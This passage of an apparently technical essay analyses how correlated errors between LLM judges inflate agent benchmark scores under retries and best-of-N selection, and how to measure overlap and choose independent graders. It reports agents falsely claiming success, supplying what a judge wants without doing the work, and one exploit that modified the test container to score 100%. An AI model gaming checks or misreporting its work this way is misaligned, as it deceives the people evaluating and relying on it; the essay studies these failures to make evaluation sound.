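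At φ = 0.4, the headline gain equals the true gain of 25 points, while the level is 10 points too high in every row. The headline gain is correct here only because noise in the grader lowers it by as much as shared errors raise it. The grader understates the gain when φ is below 0.4 and overstates it when φ is above 0.4. A correct gain is therefore not evidence that the judges are independent, and the gain can be correct even when the level is inflated.

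The break-even point also depends on task difficulty. With p = 0.2 and the same judges, it falls to about 0.21. At φ = 0.4, the headline gain is then 31 points and the true gain is 23.

The trial value of 0.4 is slightly above the correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 that *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured between three judges from different model families on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The correlation between judges of screenshots could be higher or lower.

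Zhou also calculates the inflation from any yes-or-no judge as the share of failures times the false positive rate, minus the share of successes times the rate of wrong rejections. After selection, both rates must be those for the submitted runs. At φ = 0.4, that gives 0.25 × 0.58 − 0.75 × 0.06 = 10 points, as in the table. Inflation therefore can't exceed the share of submitted runs that truly failed, but it came close when Zhou trained a small model against its own verdicts, with answers in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The model's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

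A published false positive rate can serve as g0, but not as the grader's rate on accepted failures. Suppose the grader is stricter than the selecting judge and passes only 10% of all failed runs. With s0 = 0.3 and φ = 0.4, it passes 28% of the accepted failures. When the two rates differ, φ also can't reach 1. Here its maximum is about 0.51. At that value, every failure that fools the grader has also fooled the selecting judge, and the grader passes a third of the accepted failures. Anyone trying out values of φ should check that the resulting pass rate stays within such limits.

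With an identical grader and many attempts, the inflation is 1 − c. The next table lists it for a judge with s1 = 0.9.

| True success per attempt | s0 = 0.1 | s0 = 0.2 | s0 = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 31 points | 47 points | 57 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 18 points | 25 points |
| 80% | 3 points | 5 points | 8 points |

Weak agents gain the most from a shared judge because they have the most failures for it to wrongly pass. In the limit, the 20% agent and the 80% agent both score 100%. This damages comparisons between agents more than a constant error would. Shared errors favor weaker models even without retries. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges overstate the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves.

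### Numeric scores and the winner's curse

When the selecting judge gives numeric scores, the winning score is too high on average, even if the judge's scores for each run are correct on average. This happens because a run is more likely to win when the judge happens to overrate it.

This is the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) cites 1971 work on auctions by Capen and others. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same effect for decisions in general, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-step proof. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best run, and its true quality is no higher. So the judge overrates the winner by at least as much as it overrates the truly best run, and its error on the truly best run averages zero.

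If ten runs are equally good and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the top score exceeds that run's true quality by 1.54σ on average, according to Smith and Winkler. The average excess is 0.85σ with three runs and 0.56σ with two, so most of the inflation comes from the first few runs. Real differences in quality between runs reduce it. For three runs whose true qualities are one σ apart, the excess is 0.54σ, according to a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler, which replaced their original figure of 0.22σ.

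If true quality varies from run to run with the same standard deviation, σ, as the judge's errors, the scores have a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 1.41σ. The best of ten then averages 1.54 × 1.41σ = 2.18σ above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so half of that lead, 1.09σ, is a real gain in quality and the other half is error.

If a second judge scores the winner, and its errors are the same size as the first judge's and have correlation ρ with them, the winner's measured lead averages 1.09σ + ρ × 1.09σ. That is 1.09σ for an independent judge, 1.52σ at ρ = 0.4 and 2.18σ when the first judge's score is reused. Scores from an independent numeric judge give the right gain on average, but those from an independent yes-or-no judge shrink it, because that judge's errors can only turn successes into failures and failures into successes.

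A judge that misreads a task's instruction may overrate all ten runs of that task by the same amount. An error that is equal across runs doesn't change which run wins, so it doesn't add to the winner's curse, but it raises the reported score with or without selection.

Real judges also give coarser scores than those in the normal model. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement arose because some prompts got better responses in general, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. Under the normal model, picking the response with the highest score captures a share of the best possible gain equal to the correlation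 within a prompt. That would be 27%, but the measured share was 21%. Ties are one likely reason for the shortfall, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score about two thirds of the time. In a separate test with pairs of responses, asking for a direct comparison instead of two scores raised the captured share from 21% to 61%.

The curse also applies to picking the best system from a leaderboard, even with a perfect grader, because the top entry was probably lucky in its tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that the leading score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points. A developer who tries many retry settings and publishes the best result adds a little of this inflation to any caused by the judges.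 Adding tasks reduces the inflation from picking the best result, roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, but it doesn't reduce the inflation from a shared judge. With 50,000 tasks, the score from the identical grader in the example would still be 25 points too high.

### Pass@k when the grader makes mistakes

A fallible grader can greatly inflate pass@k, even though no judge selects among the runs. If an agent can't do a task at all, every run fails, but the grader still passes each failure with probability g0. If the grader's errors are independent across runs, the chance of at least one pass in ten is 1 − (1 − g0)^10. That is 89% with a false positive rate of 20%, and 40% with a rate of 5%. The 20% rate is slightly below the rate of at least 22% that Rosset and colleagues measured for WebJudge.

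So an agent that can't do 10% of the tasks could still have a reported pass@10 of about 99%, if the grader passes at least one of its runs on every other task. When the grader is a model, a perfect pass@10 like Surfer 2's on WebVoyager is therefore weak evidence that the agent can do every task.

The 89% depends heavily on the errors being fresh. Ten failed runs of one task tend to look alike, and a judge that recognizes the first failure will often recognize the rest. Here are three ways for a grader to have an average false positive rate of 20% on impossible tasks:

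| How the errors fall | Reported pass@10 on impossible tasks |
| --- | --- |
| A fresh 20% chance on every run | 89% |
| A 40% chance on half the tasks, none on the other half | 50% |
| Every run passes on a fifth of the tasks, none on the rest | 20% |

The average rate alone doesn't distinguish between these cases. That takes several graded runs of the same task.

### Hard tasks stay hard

An agent nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others, and retries do little for the second group. The retry formulas don't account for this variation because they use the same p for every task.

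Iyengar gives an example from mathematics in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, answers correctly on 27% of its attempts, averaged across 128 problems. If the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

*MolmoWeb*'s results for computer use also show that passes, whether correctly judged or not, cluster by task. If all tasks were equally hard, the 8B agent's one-run scores would imply at least one pass in four runs on 82% of Online-Mind2Web tasks and 99.8% of WebVoyager tasks. The reported figures were 60.5% and 94.7%.

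Clustering makes things worse for an agent with a retry loop. Easy tasks leave the loop early, mostly with correct runs. Later attempts are nearly all on hard tasks, where failures outnumber successes, so a pass is more likely to be a mistake. Stroebl and colleagues found this in their programming experiments and built a two-group model to explain it. For Llama 3.1 8B, they put 58% of tasks in an easy group, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% in a hard group, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct solution and 25% of wrong ones.

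Applying the retry formula to each group separately shows how quickly acceptance loses its value:

| Attempt on which the tests first accept | Accepted solutions that are correct |
| --- | --- |
| First | 84% |
| Second | 58% |
| Third | 42% |
| Later attempts, approaching | 37% |

After ten attempts, true success is about 71%, but an identical grader would report 99%. A prediction based only on the average success rate, 56%, would put true success at 84%. Uneven difficulty therefore reduces the true gain from 28 points to 15 but barely changes the reported score.

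In this model, later attempts still raise true success slightly. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a false pass does four times as much harm as a correct solution does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models they tested this way. Similarly, an agent that books the wrong flight and reports success can do more harm than one that books nothing, but a benchmark that scores both as zero doesn't measure that difference.

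### Errors repeat across attempts

The formulas also assume that a judge that correctly rejects one failure may still accept the next. If its errors instead depend on the task, the effect on a retry loop can be the opposite of the effect of hard tasks. If p = 0.5 and s1 = 0.9 as before, but the selecting judge accepts every failure on 30% of the tasks and none on the other 70%, its average false positive rate is still 0.3. On the 70%, the judge now accepts only real successes. On the 30%, the loop stops at the first attempt about 95% of the time, and fewer than half of the accepted runs are correct. True success after ten attempts rises from 75% to about 84%, while the score from an identical grader is still nearly 100%, so the inflation falls from 25 points to 16.

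The damage from wrong passes also depends on which tasks they occur on, and is greatest on hard tasks, where the loop keeps producing failures. Iyengar found that one verifier of software patches was more lenient on easy issues, which would limit the damage. Using separate verifier rates for each issue instead of one average roughly halved the error in predicting success, from 5.35 to 2.74 points. Computer-use judges may behave differently, since mistakes can go unnoticed in more places in a long task.

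Repeated errors also explain why asking the selecting judge again may not raise the ceiling. Iyengar tested this with eight judges on answers to competition mathematics problems, choosing one judge at random for each verdict. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a proportionally larger increase. The ceiling depends on the ratio of these two rates, so it fell on most of these problems. On graduate-level science questions, where fewer wrong answers fooled most of the judges, majority voting improved true success by 1 to 5 points.

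The formulas fit a retry loop with feedback even less well, because its attempts are no longer independent. If the criticism is sound, p rises from one attempt to the next, and the formulas underestimate the true gain. But the agent may also learn to supply whatever the judge found missing without doing the work, for example by confidently stating that it applied the filter, and this raises s0. Both effects raise the acceptance rate, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

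s0 also depends on the agent being judged. Iyengar compared 17 models whose programs faced the same unit tests, and the share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to detect. Stroebl and colleagues found that a weak model's accepted solutions are wrong more often. The two findings are compatible because a weak model produces many more wrong solutions in the first place. A false positive rate measured on last year's agent is therefore probably too low for this year's, even if the judge and its prompt haven't changed.

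## Measuring how far two judges make the same mistakes

The formulas in the previous section depend on how often two judges pass the same failed runs, which can't be calculated from each judge's accuracy alone. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested judges on long recordings of people using desktop software. They created failures by pairing a recording with the instruction for a closely related task, so the work looks complete but doesn't meet the request. On the harder part of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 24.6% of the failures and GPT-5.5 passed 10.0%. If Opus 4.7 selected runs and GPT-5.5 graded them, these rates would be consistent with GPT-5.5 passing anywhere from none to 41% of the failures that Opus 4.7 had accepted.

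### Counting the failures that fool both judges

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring error overlap directly, because a judge built on a different model helps only if its errors are different. For a retry loop or best-of-N selection, the measurement takes five steps:

1. Collect runs from the current agent on the benchmark's own tasks. Keep every attempt, including those the selecting judge rejected.
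2. Have people label each run as a success or a failure without seeing either judge's verdict.
3. Record the selecting judge's original verdict, and run the grading judge with the same prompt, screenshots and number of votes as in the benchmark.
4. Separate the failed runs from the successful ones.
5. Among the failed runs that the selecting judge passed, find the share that the grader also passed. Compare it with the grader's false positive rate on all failed runs.

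The first step requires the current agent because a false positive rate measured on one agent may not hold for another, as Iyengar's results showed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by mathematical analysis.

Here is an example with 100 failed runs:

| | Grader passes | Grader rejects | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting judge passes | 15 | 15 | 30 |
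| Selecting judge rejects | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| All | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The grader has an overall false positive rate of 20%, but it passes 15 of the 30 failures (50%) that the selecting judge accepted. If the two judges' errors were unrelated, the grader would pass about 6 of those 30. The correlation φ from the previous section is 0.49 here.

Suppose 25 of every 100 submitted runs are failures. At the overall rate, 5 of those failures would be expected to pass, compared with 12 or 13 at the measured rate.

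The 50% estimate is rough because it rests on only 30 runs, and its 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 67%. If the selecting judge is stricter and passes only 10% of failures, it takes 300 failed runs to find 30 that it accepted. Runs of the same task also tend to fail in the same way, so resampling whole tasks instead of single runs gives a more realistic interval.

Mistakes in the human labels look like shared errors. If a person marks a good run as a failure and both judges correctly pass it, the table counts it as a failure that both judges missed. Suppose that 5 of the 15 shared passes were mislabeled this way. The grader's rate on accepted failures would then be 10 of 25, or 40%, and its overall rate would be 15 of 95, or 16%. A second person should therefore recheck the runs that both judges passed, mixed with other runs so that the reviewer can't tell which ones they are.

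A matching table for the successful runs shows how many real successes the grader rejects after the selecting judge accepts them. These rejections can offset the wrong passes in the score. If the agent receives the judge's criticism, first and later attempts need separate tables, because the agent produced the later runs in response to that judge.

### Why raw agreement is the wrong measure

Raw agreement is high whenever both judges are competent, and even on failed runs alone it doesn't show how many errors they share. These two pairs of judges have each graded 100 failed runs:

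| | First pair | Second pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures that each judge passes | 10 | 30 |
| Failures that both judges pass | 1 | 21 |
| Agreement between the judges | 82% | 82% |
| Grader's pass rate on accepted failures | 10% | 70% |

The judges in the first pair make unrelated errors, and a grader from that pair would catch nine in ten of the failures the selecting judge missed. A grader from the second pair would catch three in ten.

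The share of errors that two judges have in common can mislead in the other direction. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check single requirements in research reports and in the records of coding agents. The errors of three leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped by 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding records. Peng and colleagues call this surprisingly low and conclude that the models are not interchangeable as judges.

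Accurate judges make few errors, so their errors would rarely overlap by chance. The three models had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on met and unmet requirements) of about 93% on the reports and 87% on the coding records, which we can treat as error rates of about 7% and 13%. Overlap here means the errors both judges made divided by all the errors either made. At those error rates, unrelated errors would overlap by about 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding records. The measured overlap is roughly three to four times that, which corresponds to a correlation slightly above 0.2. The judges therefore share more errors than chance would explain, though they also make different ones.

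### Judges of text share many errors

Kim and colleagues compared language models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

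Those percentages don't apply to pass-or-fail grading, where two wrong judges always give the same verdict, so the factors behind them are more useful. Accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies made them. Once the analysis controlled for accuracy, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to agreement on Helm.

Kim and colleagues used each company's most accurate model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of weaker models, as mentioned in the previous section, especially those from the judge's own company.

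Two studies measured the correlation between judges' errors directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better. Both studies convert the average correlation into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges that would provide about as much information as the actual panel. For n judges with mean correlation r, this is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.39 therefore provide 9/4.1, or about 2.2, effective votes.

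| Study | Judges | Items | Mean correlation | Effective votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | Nine, from seven model families | 1,000 pairs of sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | The same nine | 1,000 pairs of responses | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 1,133 pairs of responses | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 400 pairs of responses | 0.56 | 1.4 |

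The three judges in the last row are the most like those a developer would choose today. They averaged 92% accuracy, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. If the selecting judge and the grader each passed 8% of failed runs and their errors had the same correlation of 0.56, the grader would pass about 60% of the failures that the selecting judge had accepted. Better judges would let fewer failures through overall, but a second judge from another company would catch less than half of the failures the first one missed.

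Two judges may make the same mistakes because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, and the mean correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Ambiguity, at least as measured by human disagreement, therefore explains little of the correlation. The cause hardly matters for score inflation, because any failure that both judges pass counts as a success.

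*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) takes the errors about which one judge was most confident and measures how often other judges repeated them. This is closer to the measure needed for a retry loop. The first judge was Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. Three language models from different companies repeated its wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on those items, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. The items were essays, chat replies and written answers to questions. Some of the overlap may reflect rating conventions that people followed but that were not written down for the judges. Still, best-of-N selection submits the runs that a judge rates most highly, so overlap on confident errors may matter more than the average correlation.

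None of these four studies graded computer-use runs, let alone runs from a retry loop. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a case from search research in which the same model, Umbrela, both reordered search results and graded them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela as the grader, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human assessors. Reordering with Umbrela also improved the human scores, so part of the gain was real.

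### Judges of phone, web and desktop runs

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the five-step procedure in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. They collected 931 runs by phone agents, 439 of which people labelled as failures. To study shared errors, they applied five judge designs to every run, first with GPT-5-mini and then with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and looked for runs that at least four of the five designs misjudged.

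By that standard, GPT-5-mini wrongly passed 18 failures and Qwen wrongly passed 71, including 17 of GPT-5-mini's 18. If GPT-5-mini had selected runs and Qwen had graded them, Qwen would have passed 94% of the failures GPT-5-mini accepted, compared with 16% of all failures. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini would have passed 17 of the 71 failures Qwen accepted, or 24%, compared with 4% of all failures. The correlation between their errors is 0.44 whichever judge selects the runs, close to the maximum of 0.47 possible with these error counts.

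Two judges can have very different error rates and still share nearly all of the stricter judge's wrong passes. Wang and colleagues emphasize that GPT-5-mini erred mostly by rejecting good runs, while Qwen erred mostly by passing bad ones. They suggest that the runs both models misjudged were ambiguous. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since pairs of annotators initially agreed on only 88.4% of them. The four-of-five rule selects the most deceptive failures, so 94% is probably too high for two ordinary judges. But a retry loop is also most likely to submit those failures.

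In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) studied how often single judges wrongly approve web and desktop runs. They define agreement bias as the tendency of multimodal models, which take images as well as text, to approve whatever behavior they are given to judge. They tested 14 model set-ups on about 1,300 runs, using the benchmarks' scripts as the reference. The set-ups correctly approved 80% to 96% of successful runs, but wrongly approved 22% (GPT-5) to 66% (Gemini 2.5 Lite) of failed ones. The bias remained when the judge and the agent came from different model families, and when the judge received none of the agent's own text.

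Agreement bias and error correlation are different problems. If two judges each pass a random 40% of failures, both have a strong agreement bias, but their errors are unrelated. If one judge selects runs and the other grades them, the grader would still pass 40% of the failures the first judge accepted, and a positive correlation between their errors would raise that share. Andrade and colleagues report error rates for each model but not how often two models passed the same failed run, so their results can't be used to measure how much correlation adds.

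An older form of bias is a judge's preference for runs by its own model, as in the 2024 WebVoyager comparison described earlier. He and colleagues reported these success rates:

| Judge | Runs by GPT-4V | Runs by GPT-4o | Runs by Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V | 57.1% | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 64.1% | 55.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.1% | 54.9% | 61.6% |

The table has no human grades for the same runs, so it can't show whether a judge favored its own model's work or missed mistakes it would have made itself. One of He and colleagues' examples suggests how a judge could miss such mistakes. When GPT-4o looked for one-way flights, it often left the "one way" option unselected, apparently treating a departure date as enough. A GPT-4o judge that did the same would pass those runs. The table is mainly of historical interest, because all three models are now obsolete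 and it compares agents with judges instead of one judge with another.

Browser Use, which sells browser agents, had 11 judges grade the same 104 finished runs by an agent based on GPT-5.5. Its co-founder Zunic reports in *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark* that the success rate ranged from 62.5% with the strictest judge to 83.7% with the most lenient. The judges all agreed on 57 runs, passing 48 and rejecting 9, and disagreed on the other 47. The company has human labels for these runs, but the post doesn't compare them with the verdicts, so it doesn't show how many errors the judges share. Some of the 48 unanimous passes could be failures that every judge missed.

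### Where shared errors come from

No model can find a mistake that leaves no trace in its input. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) added single faults to correct runs at a simulated support desk. A judge that received only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault that didn't change the reply. Those flags were false alarms that happened to fall on faulty runs, because the judge had exactly the same input for the matching correct runs. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

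Computer-use judges often receive only some of the screenshots from a run. He et al. found that GPT-4V agreed with people on 75.3% of runs when it received only the last screenshot, and on 85.3% when it received them all. If the selecting judge and the grader both receive only the last few screenshots, switching either one to another provider's model can't reveal a mistake that appears only in earlier screenshots.

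*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested judges on the records of agents that use software tools, including customer-service agents. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3-70B all rated runs as less likely to have failed when the agent reported success than when it admitted failure, whatever had happened. The judges also treated long sequences of actions as a sign of completion, even when none of the actions had made the required change. The three models come from different companies, so switching providers probably won't remove this kind of error. Withholding the agent's statements from the judge removes one cause, but Andrade and colleagues found agreement bias even when judges didn't see those statements.

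Work that merely looks finished can have the same effect. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction from Qwen 3.6 27B, it classified 98.9% of the recordings as successful, whether or not they matched the instruction. A judge that gives the instruction too little weight will therefore tend to pass any orderly run.

If a task is vaguely worded and most models interpret it differently from the human reviewers, many judges will be counted as making the same error. One Browser Use task asked the agent to open a recommended "space" on a website and report how many followers one of its top contributors had. The page of recommended spaces required a login, so the agent used another public space and correctly reported 227 followers. Five judges passed the run and six rejected it, because the task didn't make clear whether a substitute was acceptable. Using a judge from another provider may change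 the verdict on such a run, but it can't settle what the task meant.

Common training is the source of shared mistakes that changing provider is most likely to reduce, but the evidence suggests that the reduction is small. In Kohli's study, judges from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 across families. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and smaller open-weight ones was only 0.07, though the smaller models were also much less accurate.

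A judge from a different provider can still catch individual mistakes. In one example from Lù and colleagues, the agent was supposed to update a project and notify colleagues, but the recording also showed a post to an all-staff channel. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it. The counting procedure shows whether cases like this are common enough to matter for a particular pair of judges.

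### Panels and repeated votes

Repeated votes from one judge reduce its random errors but not its consistent ones, as the Surfer-H example showed. Peng and colleagues found that most of the improvement came within three to five votes. The benefit can be even smaller for computer-use runs. Andrade and colleagues tested a judge that reasoned step by step and found that switching from single verdicts to majority votes changed the share of failures it caught from 47% to 48% on web tasks and from 63% to 62% on desktop tasks.

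Zunic argues that combining judges works because their noise is random, and recommends taking the median of three numeric scores. This made Browser Use's overall score steadier, with repeat gradings differing by about a point. But the post describes runs where one judge finds a hidden fault and gives 10, while the others give 96 and 98. The median is 96, so the run passes. Zunic acknowledges that the result is "consistent, not correct", and accepts missing some real faults in return for stability.

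A panel of different models should do better than a single judge if its members fail on different runs. By majority vote, Kohli's nine judges were right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. Weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, except for one unstable method that closed about 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

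Hossain and colleagues found that mixing leading and open-weight models did help on pairs of responses that tested safety. By majority vote, a panel of six leading and five open-weight models was right on 71.3% of them, while the six leading models alone were right on 67.3%. But on the more general RewardBench pairs, the mixed panel scored 91.5%, while the three-model panel of GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3%. The mixed panel's errors were more independent in both tests, but on RewardBench this didn't make up for its weaker members.

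A grading panel has a further problem if it includes the selecting judge. For example, a panel of three might decide by majority, with the selecting judge passing 30% of failed runs, the other two passing 20% each, and all their errors unrelated. This panel passes 13.6% of all failed runs. But when the selecting judge has already accepted a failed run, its vote is certain to be a pass, so only one more is needed. The panel passes 36% of those failures, even though the other two members' errors are unrelated to the selecting judge's.

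Adding graders also doesn't add agent runs. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 response pairs from one category of RewardBench and had ten judges compare the responses. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples when they treated every vote as a separate observation, and in 52% when they counted each pair once. Likewise, if five graders each score the same 300 benchmark tasks, they produce 1,500 votes but only 300 tasks' worth of evidence about the agent.

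Independent evidence can help more than additional votes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a payment-approval experiment in which an agent and its judge could agree because both relied on the same outdated source. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

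## Choosing an independent grader and sampling runs for it

A grader can correct for the score inflation caused by a shared judge only if it catches failures that the selecting judge accepted. Final-state scripts, blind human reviewers and model verifiers built differently from that judge can all do this, but each makes different mistakes.

| Grader | Works best for | Typical error | How it could share the selecting judge's errors |
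| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script that tests the final state | Files, settings, databases | Rejects valid solutions that its author didn't foresee | Both overlook the same requirement |
| People who don't know the verdicts | Live websites, loosely worded tasks | Give credit to work that looks finished | Both trust an orderly run |
| Differently built model verifier | Large numbers of runs | Varies; the best one so far rejects many good runs | Same model or same evidence |

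### Scripts reject good work and miss what they don't test

An agent can't pass a script's check just by claiming success. In *Veritas*, a paper on generating such scripts, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let the final state override the agent's own record. An agent can write that it canceled a booking when it didn't, and only the database shows whether the booking was canceled.

The more common problem is that scripts are too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 model judges and the scripts from five benchmarks against expert labels for 1,302 web-agent runs on those benchmarks. When a script passed a run, it was right 83.8% of the time, but the scripts passed only 55.9% of the runs the experts had labeled successful. One task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The script accepts only the park's name, so it fails an agent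 that gives the right park in a full sentence.

The model judges erred in the other direction, by passing failed runs. None had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed were failures. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, recognized 83.1% of the true successes.

Strict scripts can also change rankings. On WebArena, the experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 33.3%, but the scripts gave them 25.6% and 29.5%. The GPT-4o judge also reversed the order, scoring them at 50.0% and 52.6%.

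The scripts also shrink the measured gain from retries. The WebArena results for all four agents imply that the scripts passed about 54% of true successes and 9% of true failures. By the earlier formula for an independent grader, a true gain of 20 points would be measured as about 9 points.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that scripts had marked as failures. The scripts had wrongly rejected 10.7% of them, and another 4.7% had failed because the task was broken. The share wrongly rejected was 14.0% on OSWorld, 21.7% on WebArena and zero on WorkArena, a benchmark of office workflows. The samples for these benchmarks contain only 23 to 57 runs each. Because the review covered only runs marked as failures, it can't show how often scripts pass runs that should fail.

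A script wrongly passes work when it doesn't test something important or gives it too little weight. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, had coding models write 603 scripts for office tasks, and every script gave the reference answer full marks. Shi, Sharma and colleagues then changed the most important number in the finished document for 38 of the tasks (*Who Grades the Graders?*, 2026). None of the 38 scripts failed the changed document. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and the other 13 caught the error but averaged it with so many other checks that the score fell by at most 10.7%.

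A model wrote those scripts, so the result doesn't give an error rate for official benchmarks. But official scripts can also be crude. Shi and colleagues describe an OSWorld 2.0 task that has dozens of steps but a script that makes only one comparison with a reference file. A leading model scored 0 on the task, and two weaker models scored 1.

Evaluators can test a script before trusting it. Zhang and colleagues check official scripts with the reference solution, which should pass, and with an untouched starting state, an unfinished run and a result with one corrupted file, which should all fail. They also delete checks from the script to see whether any of the test runs exposes the gap. It would be useful to add a correct solution that takes an unusual route, since scripts often fail on these. The script should also run where the agent can't alter it. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit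 that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three software benchmarks, because the agent could modify the container where the tests ran.

### The Universal Verifier

On live websites, a model verifier usually has to work from the recording. The most detailed test of such a verifier is the April 2026 study by Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft and Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents.

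The Universal Verifier scores each success criterion twice, first from the agent's text and actions alone and then with the relevant screenshots. A difference between the two scores can expose an invented claim. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved by 6.2% on a standard measure, but the page on its screen showed 2.8%. The verifier also searches for side effects, such as adding a product to the cart when the user asked only about shipping costs. It then returns a process score, which doesn't penalize the agent for obstacles such as a sold-out product, and an outcome verdict on whether the user got what they asked for. The outcome verdict is the one to compare with a success rate. Grading a typical run with 47 screenshots takes 65 model calls.

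Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on runs from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. Microsoft staff had labeled 140 of the runs, and Browserbase's annotators had labeled the other 106. The table shows the false positive rate and the miss rate, which is the share of true successes that the judge rejects.

| Judge and model | False positives, 140 runs | Misses, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | Misses, 106 runs |
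| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Both sets of labels favor the new verifier somewhat. Its designer also used the 140 runs as the development set and tried 32 versions on them. Only about 59 of the runs are failures, so even one wrong pass would be compatible with a true wrong-pass rate of up to 9%.

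The annotators gave their final labels for the 106 runs after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdicts. We reconstructed from the published rates that they counted 29 runs as successes before seeing the verdicts and 17 afterwards. At both stages, 11 of the verifier's 15 passes matched the annotators' labels. The verifier's miss rate was 18 of 29 (0.62) against the blind labels and 6 of 17 (0.35) against the later ones. Its false positive rate hardly changed, from 0.05 to 0.04.

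The low false positive rate thus holds up against blind labels, but the miss rate of about 0.3 doesn't. The older judges still compare badly. Even if they had passed all 12 runs that changed from success to failure, the false positive rate against the blind labels would be about 0.53 for the WebVoyager judge and 0.31 for WebJudge.

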